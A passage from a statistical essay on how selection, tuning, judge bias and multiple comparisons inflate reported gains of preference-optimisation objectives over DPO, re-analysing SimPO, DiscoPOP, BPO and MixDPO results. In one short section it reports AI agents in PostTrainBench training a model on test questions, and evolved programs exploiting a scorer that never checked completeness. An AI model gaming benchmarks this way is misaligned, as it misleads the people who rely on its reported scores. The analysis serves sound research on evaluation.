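Only noise that differs between candidates inflates the winner's reported gain. An easy set of prompts raises every score by about the same amount, so it changes neither which model wins nor its lead over the baseline. If the candidates' scores have correlation $\rho$, the independent part of the noise is the standard error times $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a standard error of 1.4 points and a correlation of 0.5, the independent noise is 1.0 point, and the gain of the best of 20 candidates is overstated by 1.8 points instead of 2.6. The spread of 1.4 points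 across three SimPO seeds needs no such reduction, because all three runs answered the same prompts.

Prompts also add to the inflation when they happen to suit one candidate better than the others. Repeating the evaluation on the same prompts does not remove this effect.

### Where selection happens

Developers can save several checkpoints during one training run and keep the one with the best score. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights, but each generates new answers, so their scores also differ by chance. If answers and verdicts add 1.1 points of noise, as estimated earlier, the best score among five equally good checkpoints will be on average 1.3 points above their true win rate.

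When researchers choose the best of several training seeds, the chosen checkpoint may really be better than the others, but a new seed should give only an average result. In the SimPO runs by Cho and colleagues, the best of three seeds was 1.6 points above the mean.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, show that choosing the best seed can reverse a comparison even without measurement noise. They ran three strategies in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their scores, using 40 seeds for each. One task, planning cheap data transfers, had a deterministic scorer. On that task, EvoX ranked last of the three strategies by average single-run score and first by the best score from 40 runs. Its runs varied more, so it gained more from extra attempts. Two methods are therefore comparable only if each had the same number of attempts.

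The choice of judge version can also change which method scores highest. Meng and colleagues report MT-Bench scores from both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for ten models in each of four training set-ups. SimPO has or ties for the highest score in all four set-ups when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, but in none when GPT-4 is. They warn that small MT-Bench differences may be random, but a paper that reported only one judge's scores would give a different impression of SimPO.

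The same problem arises with benchmarks. Testing four models on four metrics gives 16 comparisons. If two methods are equally good and the comparisons are independent, the new method has a 33% chance of at least one significant win. Results on related metrics are correlated, which lowers this figure, but a paper that highlights its best column still overstates the gain.

### Tuning the new method harder than its baseline

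If researchers try 20 settings for a new objective and one for DPO, the new objective's score is inflated by the full 2.6 points and DPO's is not inflated at all. Tuning also finds settings that are truly better, which gives the new method an advantage that doesn't come from its objective. If researchers try the same number of settings for both methods, the expected inflation cancels, provided that the scores are equally noisy.

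Meng and colleagues tuned every method they compared, but some methods had more settings to try. The ranges they list allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If they ran every combination and all were equally good, SimPO's best score would be on average 2.23 standard deviations too high and DPO's 1.63. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the difference is 0.8 points, about a third of SimPO's 2.6-point lead in raw win rate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The true bias is probably smaller, since similar settings produce similar models. Two older methods also had at least 48 combinations and still scored below SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. The sampling temperature for the Llama-3-Base models may even have favoured DPO, because they picked the one that suited DPO best and used it for every method.

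In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same grid of at least 24 settings, and many reported advantages disappeared. They also compared the averages of each method's three best settings, to check that no result depended on one lucky run. If 24 settings are equally good, the average of the top three is still 1.6 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.9 for the best alone. Averaging therefore removes little of the inflation in a score, but it makes a comparison less dependent on a single outlier.

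### A search for objectives scored on MT-Bench

Automated search makes selection easy to study because the number of candidates is known. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the code and MT-Bench scores of existing preference objectives and had it write new ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each valid objective and gave GPT-4 the model's MT-Bench score before it proposed the next. They evaluated about 100 objectives this way.

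Lu and colleagues then tested the seven best on AlpacaEval 2. The table includes two DPO models, one they trained themselves and one released by Hugging Face, whose training recipe they followed.

| Objective | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, their own run | 7.888 | 11.23% | 12.81% |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | 7.810 | 11.99% | 14.73% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 11.41% |
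| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11% | 13.63% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 14.89% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63% | 15.55% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27% | 12.26% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.21% | 14.78% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15% | 10.67% |

The highest MT-Bench score is 0.09 above the paper's own DPO run, about half the standard error of a paired difference under the earlier assumptions. The two DPO models differ by 0.08, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.055 between runs. With that standard deviation, if 100 objectives were all exactly as good as DPO, the best would score 7.99 on average. The actual best scored 7.98. An estimate from two runs is very rough, and many of the 100 objectives were probably worse than DPO, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, these MT-Bench scores are not evidence that any of the new objectives beats DPO.

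All seven objectives beat both DPO models on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval 2 their raw win rates average 11.6%, the same as the average for the two DPO models. We would expect this if luck had produced their lead on MT-Bench. The seven models seem to differ from each other, since their win rates range from 8% to 14% and each has a standard error of about 1 point. MT-Bench scores did not identify the better models, and the objective with the highest score came fifth of the seven in raw win rate. Because each objective was trained only once, it is also unclear whether the objectives or the training seeds caused the differences.

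Lu and colleagues chose LRML as their main discovery and named it DiscoPOP because it did well across the held-out tests, although it had ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. The held-out tests therefore served as a second round of selection. DiscoPOP's raw win rate is 2.0 points above that of their own DPO run. This gap is about 2 standard errors if the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, without adjusting for the choice among seven. Its length-controlled win rate is only 0.05 points above that of Hugging Face's DPO model.

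The best evidence for DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval 2 is a length-controlled win rate of 65.2% against the SFT model, compared with 63.3% for the same paper's DPO run. The reported standard errors are only 0.3 points. But Hugging Face's DPO model, trained with the same recipe, scored 59.9% on the same measure. The two DPO models therefore differ by 3.4 points, which is more than the 1.9-point gap between DiscoPOP and the paper's DPO run.

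Results on other tasks were mixed. On 694 Reddit posts, the judge preferred DiscoPOP's summaries to human-written ones 87.6% of the time, and DPO's 88.3% of the time. DiscoPOP did better than DPO at training a small model to write positive film reviews when $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.1, but its training had trouble converging when $\beta$ was 0.01 or below, or 2.5 or above. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$, so this weakness comes from the narrow conditions of the search rather than from noise.

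### Later searches

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) measured how much of a search's gain was luck. They had a language model rewrite the training objective of a system that ranks hotels, and scored each version on a small set of hotel searches. The 95% interval for a score was about ±0.008, while changing one component of an objective mostly moved the score by less than 0.005. Scores improved steadily as the model rewrote the objective, but on 60,000 new hotel searches the best objective beat the one it started from by only 0.0002 ($p = 0.76$), and an ordinary tuned baseline beat them both. Increasing the scoring set from 1,600 to 6,000 hotel searches halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over to new data.

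When the language model could also change the input features and combine several models, about 70% of the gains carried over. These changes had larger effects, so the same amount of noise did less harm. Patel and Patel recommend building one promising candidate by hand before any search, and going ahead only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise. If the noise on MT-Bench is taken to be the paired standard error of 0.19, a hand-made objective would have to beat DPO by about 0.5 points, more than five times the best gain Lu and colleagues found.

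*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. The search evaluated GRPO, a standard method, and 63 variants on six sets of maths problems. The best variant raised the weighted average score from 47.8 to 52.5. The paper describes the evaluation as held-out, but the search used this same average to choose which variants to develop further. About 70% of the gain comes from solving five more of the 30 competition problems in AIME25 within 32 attempts (13, up from 8). If repeated runs of one algorithm had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best of 63 variants equal to GRPO would show a gain this large on average. The variants were not all equal, since some scored well below GRPO, but measuring how much of the gain is real would require repeated runs of both GRPO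 and the best variant.

Other searches separate selection from testing more fully. *LLMZero* (2026) searches for training strategies with 500 validation and 500 test examples for each of four tasks, so the search can use the validation set and the final comparison can use the test set. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) learns its objective on simulated robot control and then applies it to language models, so luck on a language benchmark can't influence the search. *AutoPref* (2026) extends the search for preference objectives to combinatorial optimisation and uses short training runs to limit computation.

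### The significance filter

Reported gains can be inflated even when researchers test one new model once, because statistically significant results are more likely to be published. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a type M error, with M for magnitude.

Consider a direct contest on 805 prompts, which has a standard error of 1.76 points. A gain has to reach 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant win overstates it by at least 70%. The average over all significant wins is the mean of a normal distribution cut off at the threshold:

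$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta \mid \text{significant win}] = \delta + \mathrm{SE}\cdot\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

For a true gain of 2 points, $c$ is 0.82 and the average is 4.4 points.

| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average gain among significant wins | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 4.3 points | 4.3 times |
| 2 | 21% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
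| 3 | 40% | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81% | 5.6 | 1.1 |

When the true gain is small, the average published gain hardly depends on it. Anyone who uses a published gain to plan a replication will therefore choose too few prompts. For a gain of 4.4 points, the sample-size formula gives about 1,000 prompts. If the true gain is 2 points, a replication of that size has a 24% chance of success, so a failure would be weak evidence about whether the method works.

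### Correcting for many comparisons

If 20 objectives all perform exactly as well as DPO and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different from DPO at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, a difference counts as significant only if $p$ is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even when the tests are correlated.

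The correction reduces power because it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect on 805 prompts rises from 4.9 to 6.8 points, and a true gain of 5 points reaches significance 43% of the time instead of 81%. Restoring the original power takes 1.9 times as many prompts.

Holm's method loses less power than Bonferroni's when several objectives are better than the baseline. It sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. For example, if four tests have $p$-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all of them, so only 0.004 passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Both methods give the same guarantee against false alarms. But Holm's method doesn't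 help a paper that makes a claim only about its best objective, because the threshold for the smallest $p$-value is the same under both methods.

For both methods, the number of tests must include every candidate tried, even abandoned ones. For 100 objectives, the threshold is 3.48 standard errors, or about 0.66 points on MT-Bench. That threshold may still be too lenient for an automated search that uses each score to design the next candidate, because the list of tests then depends on the data. Neither correction lowers the winner's estimated gain, which remains too large.

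### Confirmation on fresh prompts and seeds

Testing the winner once on new data gives an unbiased estimate that needs no correction for the number of candidates, because luck in the new data is independent of the luck that affected the selection. Researchers have to report this estimate whatever it is. If they resume the search after a disappointing result and test another candidate on the same data, those data are no longer independent of the selection.

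How much of a retest must be new depends on the claim. A claim about a method in general needs new training runs of both the winner and the baseline, as well as new prompts. If the prompts stay the same, an objective that happened to suit them would keep that advantage even with new seeds. Cho and colleagues kept a development seed out of the final average for GAPO, which protects against a lucky seed but not against prompts that happened to favor the method.

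Researchers can split an existing benchmark, but this leaves fewer prompts for the final comparison. If they choose among 20 objectives on 400 of AlpacaEval 2's prompts and test the winner on the other 405, the final comparison can detect a gain of 7.0 points, about the same as the 6.8 points with a Bonferroni correction on all 805 prompts. The split also gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, but it makes the choice of winner noisier. Selecting on MT-Bench and confirming on AlpacaEval 2 keeps all the prompts, but if the gain then shrinks, part of the reason may be that the two benchmarks measure different things.

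### Luck and exploiting the judge

Searching for the highest score can also select models that score well for reasons other than quality, such as writing long answers that the judge favors. As with selection bias, the score overstates the model's quality, but repeating the evaluation does not remove the error.

Oved and colleagues found a clear case in a task to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The scorer never checked that a schedule contained all 100, and two of the 40 runs of one strategy produced programs that scheduled only one. The best score was more than four times any result from the other strategies. Running more seeds made it more likely that some run would find the flaw, but the exploit worked every time once it was found.

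In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents had ten hours to tune a small language model for a given benchmark, and some of them trained it on the test questions. Such a model keeps its high score when the agents use new seeds, but should lose much of it on new prompts. Different repetitions can therefore help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause of a high score | New training seeds, same prompts | New seeds and prompts, same judge | Human raters or an unrelated judge |
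|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky training run | disappears | disappears | remains |
| Training on the test prompts | remains | mostly disappears | may remain on the same prompts |
| Exploiting the judge | remains | remains | shrinks if the new raters lack the same bias |

A preference objective can benefit from a judge's bias without anyone intending it. Meng and colleagues found that CPO, an older objective, sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, and that CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average. They suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because it has no length penalty. If so, neither testing on any number of new prompts and seeds nor correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the advantage CPO gets from length.

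## Whether published gains exceed the noise

Some published gains over DPO are several times larger than their standard errors, while others, sometimes in the same table, are smaller than one standard error. The 2024 SimPO results include gains of both sizes, and later papers still copy baseline figures from those results.

### SimPO against DPO in four set-ups

Meng and colleagues tuned both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two set-ups, Base and Instruct. The Base set-ups started from models fine-tuned on public chat data and used the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The Instruct set-ups started from the developers' own chat models. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the preference pair.

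"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" calls SimPO's advantage consistent and significant. The table compares SimPO's gains in raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate with their unpaired standard errors, calculated from the standard errors in the paper's appendix. The last column also includes variation across training seeds, assuming that each method has the standard deviation of 1.4 points that Cho and colleagues observed in three SimPO runs on Mistral.

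| Set-up | DPO | SimPO | Gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors | With seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.5% | 20.8% | 8.3 points | 1.6 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.9% | 34.8% | 9.9 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 15.5% | 20.3% | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9% | 40.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Both Mistral gains are far too large to be noise, whether the claim is about the two checkpoints compared or the methods used to train them. The Llama-3-Base gain is significant for the checkpoints, but it is significant for the methods only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 1.3 points. The Llama-3-Instruct gain is not significant on an unpaired test, though it might be on a paired test of the individual verdicts.

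The results on Arena-Hard are similar, but the conclusion depends on which standard error is used. The published intervals are probably too narrow, for the reasons given earlier, while those from the win-or-loss formula for 500 prompts are probably somewhat too wide.

| Set-up | Gain on Arena-Hard | In standard errors, published intervals | In standard errors, win-or-loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
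| Mistral-Base | 6.2 points | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The gains on both Base models are significant either way. The Mistral-Instruct gain is borderline under the cautious formula. Pairing is unlikely to make the Llama-3-Instruct gain significant, because even with the published intervals, the verdicts on the two models would need a correlation above 0.84.

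MT-Bench scores are too close together to rank the methods. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the ten Llama-3-Instruct models, including the untuned starting model, all score between 6.7 and 7.0. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for MT-Bench, ten equally good models would spread over about 0.4 points by chance. SimPO leads DPO by at most 0.3 points in any of the four set-ups with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the two methods tie in all four set-ups with GPT-4 as judge.

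The ten models that show no differences on MT-Bench range from 25.3% to 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so the MT-Bench result is not evidence that they are equal. MT-Bench does register large changes, such as the increase from 5.2 to 6.5 with DPO on Llama-3-Base, which is about seven standard errors.

The gains in length-controlled win rate are 6.4, 5.3, 3.8 and 4.4 points, in the order of the tables. The appendix gives no separate standard errors for these scores. If the errors are as large as those of the raw win rates, all four gains are significant, at 2.2 to 4.1 standard errors. If length control raises the errors by 41%, as in the earlier regression example, the two Llama gains are no longer significant.

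Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison after relabelling the training pairs with a stronger reward model. DPO and SimPO then both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, so SimPO's raw gain fell from 2.6 points to zero, a change well within the noise of the two comparisons. Its length-controlled gain was 5.5 points, close to the earlier 4.4. The two metrics disagree because SimPO's answers were 11% shorter than DPO's.

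The better labels raised DPO's raw win rate by 9.6 points, nearly four times the original gap between the objectives. Meng and colleagues conclude that better data and a strong starting model reduce the differences between algorithms.

They also trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with DPO and with SimPO at three learning rates. The released SimPO model, which scored highest of the three, beat DPO by 4.6 points in length-controlled win rate and by 0.2 points on Arena-Hard. Averaged over the three learning rates, SimPO still leads DPO by 3.9 points in length-controlled win rate but trails it by 0.3 points on Arena-Hard.

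### The other methods in the same table

The appendix also allows a test of seven other objectives against DPO: IPO, KTO, CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, ORPO and R-DPO. With SimPO, this makes eight methods in four set-ups, or 32 comparisons. These are the results for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, using unpaired tests at the 5% level with no correction for their number:

| Set-up | Significantly better than DPO | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
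|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 14 | 14 |

Three of the four significant gains are SimPO's. The fourth is CPO's on Mistral-Instruct, where it had a win rate of 28.8% against DPO's 24.9%, but its answers were 79% longer. After length control, CPO is 3 points behind DPO, so its gain probably reflects the judge's preference for long answers. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, only SimPO's two Mistral gains remain significant.

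None of the seven older methods has a convincing gain over DPO in these data. This is stronger evidence than a set of non-significant results would be, because the older method did significantly worse than DPO in half of all the comparisons. However, the tests come from a paper that proposes a competing method. The researchers tried several settings for every method, but they had less reason than the inventors of KTO or ORPO to look for an unusual setting that suits those methods.

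Clerical errors can also be larger than the sampling noise. For Llama-3-Base, the main table gives CPO a raw win rate of 8.1%, and the appendix gives it 13.7%. Both tables list the same three pairs of AlpacaEval 2 scores for CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, but they match each pair to a different method. The appendix is probably right, because it assigns CPO the longest answers, and CPO's answers are the longest or second longest in each of the other set-ups. The count above is the same whichever table is right. A later paper that copied CPO's score from the wrong table would be off by 5.6 points, about four times the standard error of the difference between two such models.

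### A 2025 claim of a new best result

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, propose Bregman preference optimisation (BPO). They write the DPO loss in terms of a single ratio. In the notation used earlier,

$$R = e^{-\beta(h_w - h_l)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1 + R)$$

$R$ is 1 at the start of training and falls as the model learns to prefer the better answer. BPO replaces $\log(1+R)$ with other functions of $R$ that have the same ideal solution but weight the training pairs differently. In the recommended version, a setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight goes to pairs the model already ranks confidently.

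Kim and colleagues report the best length-controlled win rate so far for a model based on Llama-3-8B, 55.9%, compared with the previous best of 53.7% for SimPO with the relabelled data. The next table compares BPO's gains over SimPO with the noise. They give errors for BPO but not for SimPO on Llama, so the calculation assumes that the two are equal and that length-controlled scores have the same errors as raw ones.

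| Base model | Metric | SimPO | BPO | Gain | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | raw win rate | 47.5% | 51.5% | 4.0 points | 1.9 |
| | length-controlled | 53.7% | 55.9% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.5% | 38.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Base | raw win rate | 20.8% | 20.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | length-controlled | 21.5% | 23.7% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| | Arena-Hard | 16.6% | 16.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

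None of the six gains is significant on an unpaired test. The raw gain on Llama comes close, and it would be significant in a paired test if the two models' verdicts had a correlation of just 0.08. The BPO checkpoint is therefore probably better than the SimPO checkpoint by this measure. Comparing the methods, rather than these two checkpoints, also means accounting for variation across seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds were 1.4 points, the same gain would be only 1.4 standard errors, or 1.6 if the verdicts had a correlation of 0.5. The claim to the best length-controlled score depends on a gain of about one standard error.

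Kim and colleagues call BPO's gains "substantial" and those of f-PO, another generalisation of DPO, marginal. f-PO beat the first version of SimPO by 0.6 points in length-controlled win rate, and BPO beat the second version by 2.2. These gains differ by 1.6 points, which is also within the noise.

One paper's experiments on dialogue and summarisation used only 100 test prompts. Its results table marks a change from 71.5% to 72.0% as an improvement. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, so that half-point difference corresponds to one verdict out of 200.

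On dialogue, BPO beat the human-preferred answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO. If the errors follow the win-or-loss formula for 100 prompts, this 8.5-point gap is 1.2 standard errors when the two methods' results are independent, or 1.7 when their correlation is 0.5. BPO's score is also the highest of eight, each from a different value of $\lambda$, and the lowest was 46.0%, so selection probably explains some of the gap. Apart from one small dip, the scores rise to a peak and then fall as $\lambda$ increases, which is some evidence that $\lambda$ has a real effect. On summarisation, the gap was 14 points, from 47.0% to 61.0%, or 2.0 standard errors.

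### A 2026 gain that noise cannot explain

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which sorts preference pairs by the gap between their two answers' ratings. The model trains first with the DPO loss on pairs with a clear gap, then with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the closest pairs. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Llama-3-Base had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.7% after MixDPO and 16.8% after DPO.

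The results in the main AlpacaEval 2 table comparing MixDPO with DPO can be tested even without published standard errors. Every raw win rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 805, such as 295 for MixDPO and 135 for DPO. The verdicts were therefore almost certainly plain wins and losses, so the win-or-loss formula applies. MixDPO's 19.9-point gain over DPO is 9 standard errors, far more than variation across prompts or seeds could reasonably explain.

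Length control reduces MixDPO's score from 36.7% to 14.4%, which suggests that its answers are much longer than the reference answers. Its length-controlled gain over DPO is 5.1 points. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scores 4.9 points (1.7 standard errors) below DPO when ties count as half, and six of the nine other methods outscore it. The paper nevertheless says that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines on all three benchmarks.

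The result also depends heavily on one setting, the rating gap below which a pair counts as close:

| Rating gap below which a pair gets supervised fine-tuning | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| 1.0 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The starting model won 10.2% of its raw comparisons, so the last setting made it much worse. Sampling noise cannot produce differences of this size. Either the method is very sensitive to the threshold, or something else changed between runs. Repeating each setting with new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

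On other base models, the gains are small enough for noise to matter. With Mistral-Base, MixDPO won on 54 prompts and DPO on 38, a gap of 1.7 standard errors. With Qwen-2.5-7B, MixDPO won on 45 prompts and DPO on 29, a gap of 1.9 standard errors. SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that discards difficult pairs, also won on 45 prompts on that model.

### Error bars that are missing or misleading

The baseline results that papers reuse often lack usable standard errors. Kim and colleagues reprint the standard errors for the older methods on Mistral but leave them blank for Llama, because Meng and colleagues reported the relabelled Llama runs without any. A reader can estimate the standard error of a raw win rate, but not of a length-controlled one.

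Some papers print an error for length-controlled scores, but it can be badly wrong. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a best length-controlled win rate of 24.52% on Mistral-7B, with an error of 0.06 points. The leading raw win rates on the same 805 prompts have errors of about 1.3 points, and the corresponding length-controlled errors on Llama-3.1-8B are around 0.8 points. Sampling error is unlikely to differ more than tenfold between two base models with similar win rates.

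The likely explanation is the mistake described earlier, in which software treats the regression's 805 predicted win rates as data. A standard error of 0.06 points would mean the predictions had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which happens if the regression predicts nearly the same chance of winning on every prompt.

This mistake can make noise look conclusive. Another method in the Mistral column scored 23.05% with a reported error of 0.10. The 1.5-point gap between it and the best method is 13 standard errors if the reported errors are taken at face value, but only 0.8 standard errors if each score has an error of 1.3 points.

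### Gains that recur across models

SimPO's defenders can reply that testing each result separately misses the pattern. SimPO beat DPO in all four original set-ups on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and chance is unlikely to favour the same method every time. This is a good argument, and we can quantify it by treating each set-up as one observation.

The four raw AlpacaEval 2 gains average 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A t-test gives a 95% interval from 1.1 to 11.7 points and $p = 0.03$. Each set-up has its own training runs, so the spread already includes seed variation. Adding the relabelled Llama runs and the Gemma models gives six length-controlled gains, all between 3.8 and 6.4 points, with an average of 5.0 and a 95% interval from 4.0 to 6.0. The pooled result is much stronger evidence than the 4.4-point gain on Llama-3-Instruct alone.

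The calculation treats the six gains as independent, but all six use the same 805 test prompts, so an objective that happens to suit those prompts benefits every time. If models' chances of winning vary between prompts as much as assumed earlier, this shared error is only about 0.5 points. Shared tuning matters more, because one team chose the settings for both methods throughout, and the advantage of a wider search for SimPO would recur in every set-up. The preference data also overlap, since all the set-ups use UltraFeedback's prompts.

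All six also rely on GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Pang and colleagues partly tested whether the results depend on that judge by generating new answers from the released SimPO and DPO checkpoints and having GPT-4.1 judge them. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in both evaluations.

| Set-up | Raw, GPT-4 Turbo | Raw, GPT-4.1 | Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled, GPT-4.1 |
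|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.3 points | 0.8 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 4.8 | −2.7 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The gain on Llama-3-Instruct, which was the least certain in raw win rate, is almost unchanged. The other two gains disappear or reverse. On Llama-3-Base, the raw lead fell by 7.5 points, about three standard errors, so new answers and verdicts alone are unlikely to explain the drop. On Mistral-Base, both models won only about 5% of comparisons under GPT-4.1, which limits how large the gap between them can be. The ratio of SimPO's odds of winning to the other model's fell there from 1.8 to 1.2, a change within the noise.

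This does not prove that GPT-4 Turbo was biased towards SimPO. Several tuned checkpoints in the newer evaluation had lower raw win rates than their starting model, which suggests that the prompt template or decoding differed. Whatever the cause, the gain recurred across set-ups under one judge and one pipeline but did not fully carry over to another.

### A comparison with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a more independent test because they trained models with eight objectives themselves, using the equal tuning described earlier. For each base model, training with all eight objectives started from the same fine-tuned model.

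Win rates can depend heavily on how a method is tuned, which is a reason to control tuning when comparing methods. ORPO originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one loss. Running the two stages separately raised its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 10.3% to 17.8%, a gain of 5 standard errors. Adding a tuned $\beta$ to ORPO's preference loss then raised its length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points in the main experiments. SimPO is also sensitive to tuning. In a test by Meng and colleagues, its length-controlled score on Llama-3-Instruct ranged from 38.8% to 53.7% across three learning rates.

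The main finding concerns two families of losses. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. A typical pairwise loss and a typical pointwise loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta s_w - \beta s_l\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap, so adding 1 to both scores leaves it unchanged. The pointwise loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately, even when the gap is already large. These are the Arena-Hard win rates on Llama-3.1-8B:

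| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |
| Average | 20.1% | Average | 15.3% |

Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one. Eight methods can be split into a pairwise group of four and a pointwise group of four in 70 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores in the pairwise group. If the type of loss made no difference, this would happen with probability 1/70, or about 0.014. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same separation on both AlpacaEval 2 metrics, and on all three metrics with Mistral-7B.

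The test works even though neighbouring methods score too close together to separate. DPO, for example, leads APO-Zero by 1.7 points, which is only 1.3 standard errors by the published intervals. Pooling four methods per group makes a 4.9-point difference between groups clear. Each method's score already reflects the noise from its own training run and sampled answers, so the test accounts for that noise without a separate estimate.

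The grouping is open to question, because anyone who sorted the results first and then looked for a property shared by the top four would always get $p = 0.014$. This concern is somewhat weaker here because earlier work on ranking algorithms had made the same distinction and the result recurred on a second model. Cal-DPO is also hard to classify, since its loss contains a term that depends only on the gap. If it counts as pairwise, the separation is no longer complete, but the same kind of test still gives $p = 0.036$.

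The four pairwise methods score between 19.0% and 21.5%. Going by the published intervals, four equally good methods would spread at least this widely about 23% of the time. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points here, compared with 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base in the original paper. The 95% interval for the new lead is roughly −0.1 to 5.1 points, which is weak evidence of any gain but does not show that the methods are equal.

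The differences were smaller on tasks that were very easy or very hard for the model. In a summarisation test with 500 posts and a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, a range about as wide as chance alone would produce. On general instructions, the same model had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of only about 10% to 12% with most methods, and the permutation tests gave mixed results.

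Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting both scores for a prompt, and that this matters only at intermediate difficulty. Even without this mechanism, gaps would be small at the extremes of difficulty, because win rates near 10% or 90% leave less room for differences.

### How often are published gains noise?

The share of published gains that are noise is unknown. The papers examined here are not a random sample, and the 32 comparisons are one research team's retests of other people's methods, so they do not measure how often the original papers' claims hold up.

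The share of significant wins that would come from objectives with no advantage depends partly on how many new objectives are better than DPO. Suppose some fraction have a true gain, the rest are exactly as good as DPO, and each is compared directly with DPO once on 805 prompts. An objective with no advantage produces a significant win 2.5% of the time, one with a true gain of 2 points 20% of the time, and one with a true gain of 5 points 81% of the time. The table gives the resulting share.

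| Objectives with a real gain | If the real gain is 2 points | If the real gain is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 22% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 11% | 3% |

These figures would be higher if they accounted for selection among several versions and variation between seeds. They would also be higher if they included gains that papers report without any statistical test, such as the 2.2-point gain behind BPO's best score.

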